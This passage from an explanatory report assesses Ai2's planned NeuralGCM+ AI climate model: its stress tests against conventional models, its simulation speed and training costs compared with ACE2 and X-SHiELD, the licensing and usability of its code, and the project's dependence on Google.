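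NeuralGCM does not meet the requirement for separate control because its inputs include neither carbon dioxide nor aerosols. It has undergone some of the necessary stress tests, with mixed results. Ai2 has committed to further tests in warmer climates, and a radiation scheme would let researchers control carbon dioxide. The announcement does not mention aerosols, although they have affected regional rainfall and will probably decline as countries clean up their air.

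Once the model is coupled, Ai2 could run the standard CMIP experiments, which include a steady 1% yearly rise in carbon dioxide and a sudden quadrupling. A test with a warm sea but unchanged carbon dioxide cannot replace these, because it doesn't show how quickly the ocean and atmosphere warm together.

### Whether conventional models are a fair yardstick

Ai2 plans to test NeuralGCM+ in warmer climates by comparing it with conventional models. However, a model that reproduced their errors would pass. The same objection applies to testing ACE against SHiELD.

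Such a comparison could mislead, for example, in the air high above the tropics. Conventional models tend to exaggerate recent warming there, yet they are the reference in the 4 °C experiment. If NeuralGCM+ simulated less warming there than they do, it would score worse even if it was right.

Conventional physical models are still the best available check on AI simulations of a climate nobody has observed, although, as Beucler and colleagues point out, nobody can check the physical models directly against such a climate either. Agreement among physical models is stronger evidence when they differ in design and a well-understood mechanism supports the result, as with the extra warming of land. An AI model that cools the continents when the sea warms is almost certainly wrong, and comparing it with conventional models is a quick way to find the error.

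Ai2 also aims for smaller regional errors than conventional models over the past 50 years. This goal does not depend on those models being right, because the results can be compared with observations. Reproducing the cooling after the eruption of Mount Pinatubo would be another real-world test, but Ai2 would first have to add aerosols as an input to NeuralGCM+. Neither test would show that the model responds correctly to much larger changes, but failing them would make it hard to trust for those changes.

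This reply is least convincing for regional rainfall. Conventional models did not reproduce the recent drying of the air over the Southwest, so matching their results there would be weak evidence that NeuralGCM+ is right. If its results differed, Ai2 would have to find out which physical process caused the difference and test that process against observations. A hybrid with separate calculations for radiation, land and clouds would make this easier than NeuralGCM's single network does.

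## Speed, cost and access to the code

Ai2's third task is to let outside researchers run, retrain and alter NeuralGCM+. How many can will depend on how much computing the model needs and how easy the released code is to use.

### Simulated years per day

Ai2 cites a benchmark in which NeuralGCM simulated a year of the global atmosphere in eight minutes on one TPU, a chip that Google designs for machine learning. This equals 180 simulated years per day, close to what Kochkov and colleagues measured for the 1.4° version; they also timed the other grids. The speeds for the RTX 5090, a graphics card (GPU) made for gaming computers, come from *neuralgcm-torch*, an independent rewrite of the model in the PyTorch programming library. The X-SHiELD figure comes from *AI-based climate modeling with NeuralGCM*, a talk by Hoyer (2024), one of NeuralGCM's developers.

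| Model | Grid spacing | Hardware | Simulated years per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM, 2.8° | 280 km | One TPU v4 | 960 |
| NeuralGCM, 1.4° | 140 km | One TPU v4 | 190 |
| NeuralGCM, 0.7° | 70 km | One TPU v4 | 20 |
| NeuralGCM, 2.8°, PyTorch | 280 km | One RTX 5090 | 790 |
| NeuralGCM, 1.4°, PyTorch | 140 km | One RTX 5090 | 100 |
| ACE2 | 100 km | GPU | 1,500 |
| X-SHiELD | 3 km | 13,824 CPU cores | 0.05 |

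SamudrACE, which adds an ocean emulator to ACE2, also simulates about 1,500 years a day. The ocean emulator takes one step for every 20 atmosphere steps, so it adds little computation.

NeuralGCM can run without Google's chips. On the gaming card, Google's original code advances the 2.8° model by an hour in 9.9 milliseconds, or about 1,000 simulated years a day, which is as fast as on the TPU. The PyTorch version takes 12.5 milliseconds. The 1.4° model needs only about a gigabyte of memory.

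ACE2 has been compared with models that have similar grids. Watt-Meyer and colleagues found it about 700 times more energy-efficient than SHiELD with 100-kilometre cells, and 25 times more than with 400-kilometre cells. The gain in speed can be smaller, because a conventional model can run faster on more processors. In a study of how ocean temperature patterns affect climate, ACE2 ran roughly 100 times faster than the model it imitates, according to Ai2.

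### The million-fold saving over X-SHiELD

Hoyer estimated that a simulated year costs $0.08 with the 1.4° version of NeuralGCM and $80,000 with X-SHiELD, a million times as much. Most of the difference comes from X-SHiELD's finer grid. Going from 140-kilometre to 3-kilometre cells multiplies their number by about 2,200 and requires time steps about 47 times shorter. Together, these changes require roughly 100,000 times as much computation. The remaining factor of about ten covers everything else, including the change from ordinary processors to a TPU. A conventional model with 140-kilometre cells would also cost a tiny fraction of what X-SHiELD does.

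The comparison can be defended because NeuralGCM was more accurate than X-SHiELD on some measures, such as water vapour in 2020. For a researcher who wants global maps of water vapour, NeuralGCM is a reasonable choice and takes less computing power. But X-SHiELD also simulates large storm clouds and the airflow around individual mountains, and NeuralGCM produces nothing comparable.

### Counting the work behind the speed

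Beucler and colleagues tried to make such comparisons fairer in October 2026. They looked only at models that run on GPUs or similar chips, and adjusted each model's speed for the amount of information it keeps track of:

N = Y × v × l / a

where Y is simulated years per day, v the number of variables the model steps forward, l the number of layers and a the number of chips.

ACE2 simulates about eight times as many years a day as the 1.4° version of NeuralGCM, but it stores 38 numbers for each column of air, while NeuralGCM stores 193. Assuming each ran on one chip, multiplying speed by numbers stored gives about 57,000 for ACE2 and 37,000 for NeuralGCM, which reduces ACE2's lead to a factor of about 1.6. ACE2 has a finer grid, but it takes one step every six simulated hours, while NeuralGCM takes one every six simulated minutes.

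Beucler and colleagues also accounted for grids and time steps. They compared N with grid spacing (Δx) across two conventional models, two hybrids (NeuralGCM and CliMA) and two emulators. When they used Δx alone, the AI models looked consistently more efficient. Most of the difference disappeared when they used (Δx)² × Δt, the area of a cell multiplied by the time step. The models' typical distance from the fitted line fell from 0.81 to 0.24 on a logarithmic scale, or from a factor of about 6.5 to 1.7 if the logarithms are to base 10.

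AI models are fast mainly because they calculate less. They use longer time steps, fewer layers and fewer variables. Their code also runs easily on modern chips. The comparison with conventional models is rough, as Beucler and colleagues acknowledge, because it mixes carefully optimized conventional models with research code and leaves out training. It still suggests that NeuralGCM can't match an emulator's speed on the same grid, since its dynamical core needs time steps of only a few minutes to stay stable.

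Conventional models may also catch up. Most are written in Fortran for ordinary processors, and moving one to GPUs used to take years and millions of dollars. Gavin Schmidt describes a preprint from August 2026 in which Koldunov and colleagues used AI agents to translate a full ocean model into JAX quickly, without compromising its physics. The translated model runs on GPUs and can calculate derivatives automatically, so an ocean model like it could suit NeuralGCM's online training.

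### A hundred runs of 50 years

At eight minutes per simulated year, a 50-year run takes just under seven hours. A hundred such runs take about 670 TPU-hours and, at Hoyer's price, cost about $400. With 100 TPUs, they would all finish within a day.

Nobody has shown that the current model can do this. For simulations over decades, NeuralGCM's guide points users to the 2.8° rain and evaporation versions instead of the 1.4° ones. The 2.8° versions have a coarser grid but should run about five times as fast.

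Large ensembles are most useful for studying rare events. If a severe drought has a 1% chance of starting in any year, a single 50-year run has a 39% chance of containing one, but 100 runs should contain about 50. Researchers could then study conditions in the Pacific before each drought and whether such droughts become more common as the world warms. More runs would not correct the model's errors, so if its droughts are too short, they will be too short in every run. Watt-Meyer and colleagues list other uses for fast models, such as filling gaps between standard emissions scenarios and simulating ancient climates, which takes very long runs.

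Training the model costs much more than running it. Google trained the original 2.8° version on 16 TPUs for a day, or 384 TPU-hours, and the 0.7° version on 256 TPUs for three weeks, or about 129,000 TPU-hours. If each of the 50 to 100 models behind the rain version took as many TPU-hours to train as the original 2.8° version, the search for a stable one used 19,000 to 38,000 TPU-hours, about 30 to 60 times as much as the 100-run ensemble. At the price implied by Hoyer's figures, about 64 cents per TPU-hour, that would cost $12,000 to $25,000. Ai2 can easily afford this with its cloud credits from Google, but a small university group might not be able to.

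### What an ocean and more physics may cost

The eight-minute figure covers only the atmosphere. If the parts of a coupled model take turns, the time for each simulated year is

T = T_atmosphere + T_radiation + T_ocean

If Ai2 chose a conventional ocean model that simulates 20 years a day, the ocean would take 72 minutes per simulated year. Even without a radiation scheme, the full model would take 80 minutes per simulated year, and the 100 runs would take about 6,700 hours instead of 670. Doubling the speed of the atmosphere would then save only 5% of the time. In ACE2-NEMO, the conventional ocean also took most of the running time. An ocean emulator would avoid this problem, but existing emulators have trouble with heat uptake.

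A radiation scheme might take less computing time than it seems. NeuralGCM already saves time by running its neural network only once or twice an hour, and Ai2 could do the same with radiation.

The 0.7° version of NeuralGCM has a finer grid that would show western mountains somewhat better, but it runs nearly 50 times more slowly than the 2.8° version. A 50-year run would take two and a half days on one TPU and would still not include an ocean. Ai2 has not set a speed target for NeuralGCM+, but the model could be much slower than NeuralGCM and still be practical for large ensembles.

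### What is already open

Anyone can run NeuralGCM. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, lists the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows people to change it and use it commercially. Google distributes the weights of six trained versions under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA 4.0, which also allows commercial use but requires anyone who shares altered weights to do so under the same terms. The weights were originally for non-commercial use only. Hoyer announced the change in *NeuralGCM update* in December 2024, when Google also released the output of its climate simulations.

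Retraining the model is harder. NeuralGCM's main documentation mostly explains how to run finished models. The only training code it includes is pseudo-code, an outline that a computer can't execute. In May 2024 the developers wrote there that the software libraries they had used made training and modifying the model "much trickier than it needs to be", and that they were rewriting the code. NeuralGCM's *Experimental API* describes a newer interface for building models but warns that its features may change. The tutorials have moved to another repository.

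The training and inference code for the two versions of NeuralGCM in AIMIP is already public. Henn and colleagues list a permanent archive of it, under the Apache 2.0 license. Bishop reports that Ai2 will also release the code for training its new model.

The archive exists partly because Juan Antonio Añel, an executive editor of *Geoscientific Model Development*, objected in June 2026 that the AIMIP paper by Henn and colleagues relied on GitHub and other sites that don't guarantee long-term storage. According to the paper's public discussion, he rejected their first correction, then accepted the archives on 27 July. He checked whether the code was properly stored, not whether an outsider could train a working model with it.

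Public training code also lets outsiders look for mistakes. The AIMIP paper discloses one in NeuralGCM-HRD, the version with finer output. During training, a bug froze some of the random patterns that were supposed to change from step to step.

Outsiders have already started to adapt the model. *neuralgcm-torch* provides converted copies of all six versions under the original Creative Commons licence. It also includes a program for fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on new data. Its demonstration uses short samples from one month of ERA5 and checks the resulting three-day forecasts. This test is useful for weather forecasting but doesn't show whether a retrained model would stay stable for decades.

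### What Ai2 plans to release

Ai2 plans to release its models, the software for building them, and documented workflows for outside researchers to train and adapt them. It will also work to improve performance on widely used GPUs. It wants outside researchers to contribute code, and in the long term it hopes to create a shared platform that climate modelling labs improve together.

The documentation is probably the most valuable part, because the existing code is public but hard to use for training. Good instructions would also need to explain how many networks to train and how to test them, since stability depends partly on luck.

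Ai2 has not announced a release date or a licence. If Ai2 starts from Google's existing weights, their Creative Commons terms will apply to the versions it shares. If it trains new networks from scratch, it can choose its own terms.

### Other open models

Open code is common among AI climate models. Five of the six groups in AIMIP released their code under licences that allow almost any use. The exception was NVIDIA, which used its own "Software and Model Evaluation License" for cBottle. Ai2, which now promises an open model, has already released ACE2.1 under Apache 2.0.

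Other researchers are building physical models with the same tools as NeuralGCM. *JCM v1.1* (Davenport, Madan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source atmospheric model written in JAX. It is simpler than a full climate model, and researchers can differentiate it and combine it with learned parts. Hoyer is one of its developers. Climate Analytics Lab's *A Differentiable General Circulation Model* describes JAX-GCM, which takes NeuralGCM's open-source dynamical core and adds simplified physical parameterizations where NeuralGCM has a neural network. Ai2 could use such models to test physical components before adding them to NeuralGCM+.

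### Dependence on Google

For people who only want to run the model, dependence on Google is a minor problem. The code runs on ordinary GPUs, and the PyTorch version doesn't need JAX, which Google develops. Google can't withdraw the licences on versions it has already released, and copies of the weights exist outside its servers.

Maintenance is a bigger concern. In April 2026 the latest packaged release of NeuralGCM was nine months old, according to Ecosyste.ms, and people had downloaded the package about 1,700 times in the previous month. A community that small might struggle to keep the code working if Google's developers moved on to other projects. Changes to JAX could also break old code, and labs that had built their own versions would have to repair them.

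Google's support could also influence technical choices. Cloud credits give Ai2 a reason to train on Google's machines, perhaps with TPUs, and a setup that works well there may be awkward on a university's GPU cluster. Ai2 has promised to improve GPU performance, which would partly address this problem, especially if the improvements cover training as well as running the model. Outside contributors could reduce the reliance on Google's developers, but someone has to review their code and fix what breaks. Google is funding the project for three years, and neither organization has said who will pay for that work afterwards.
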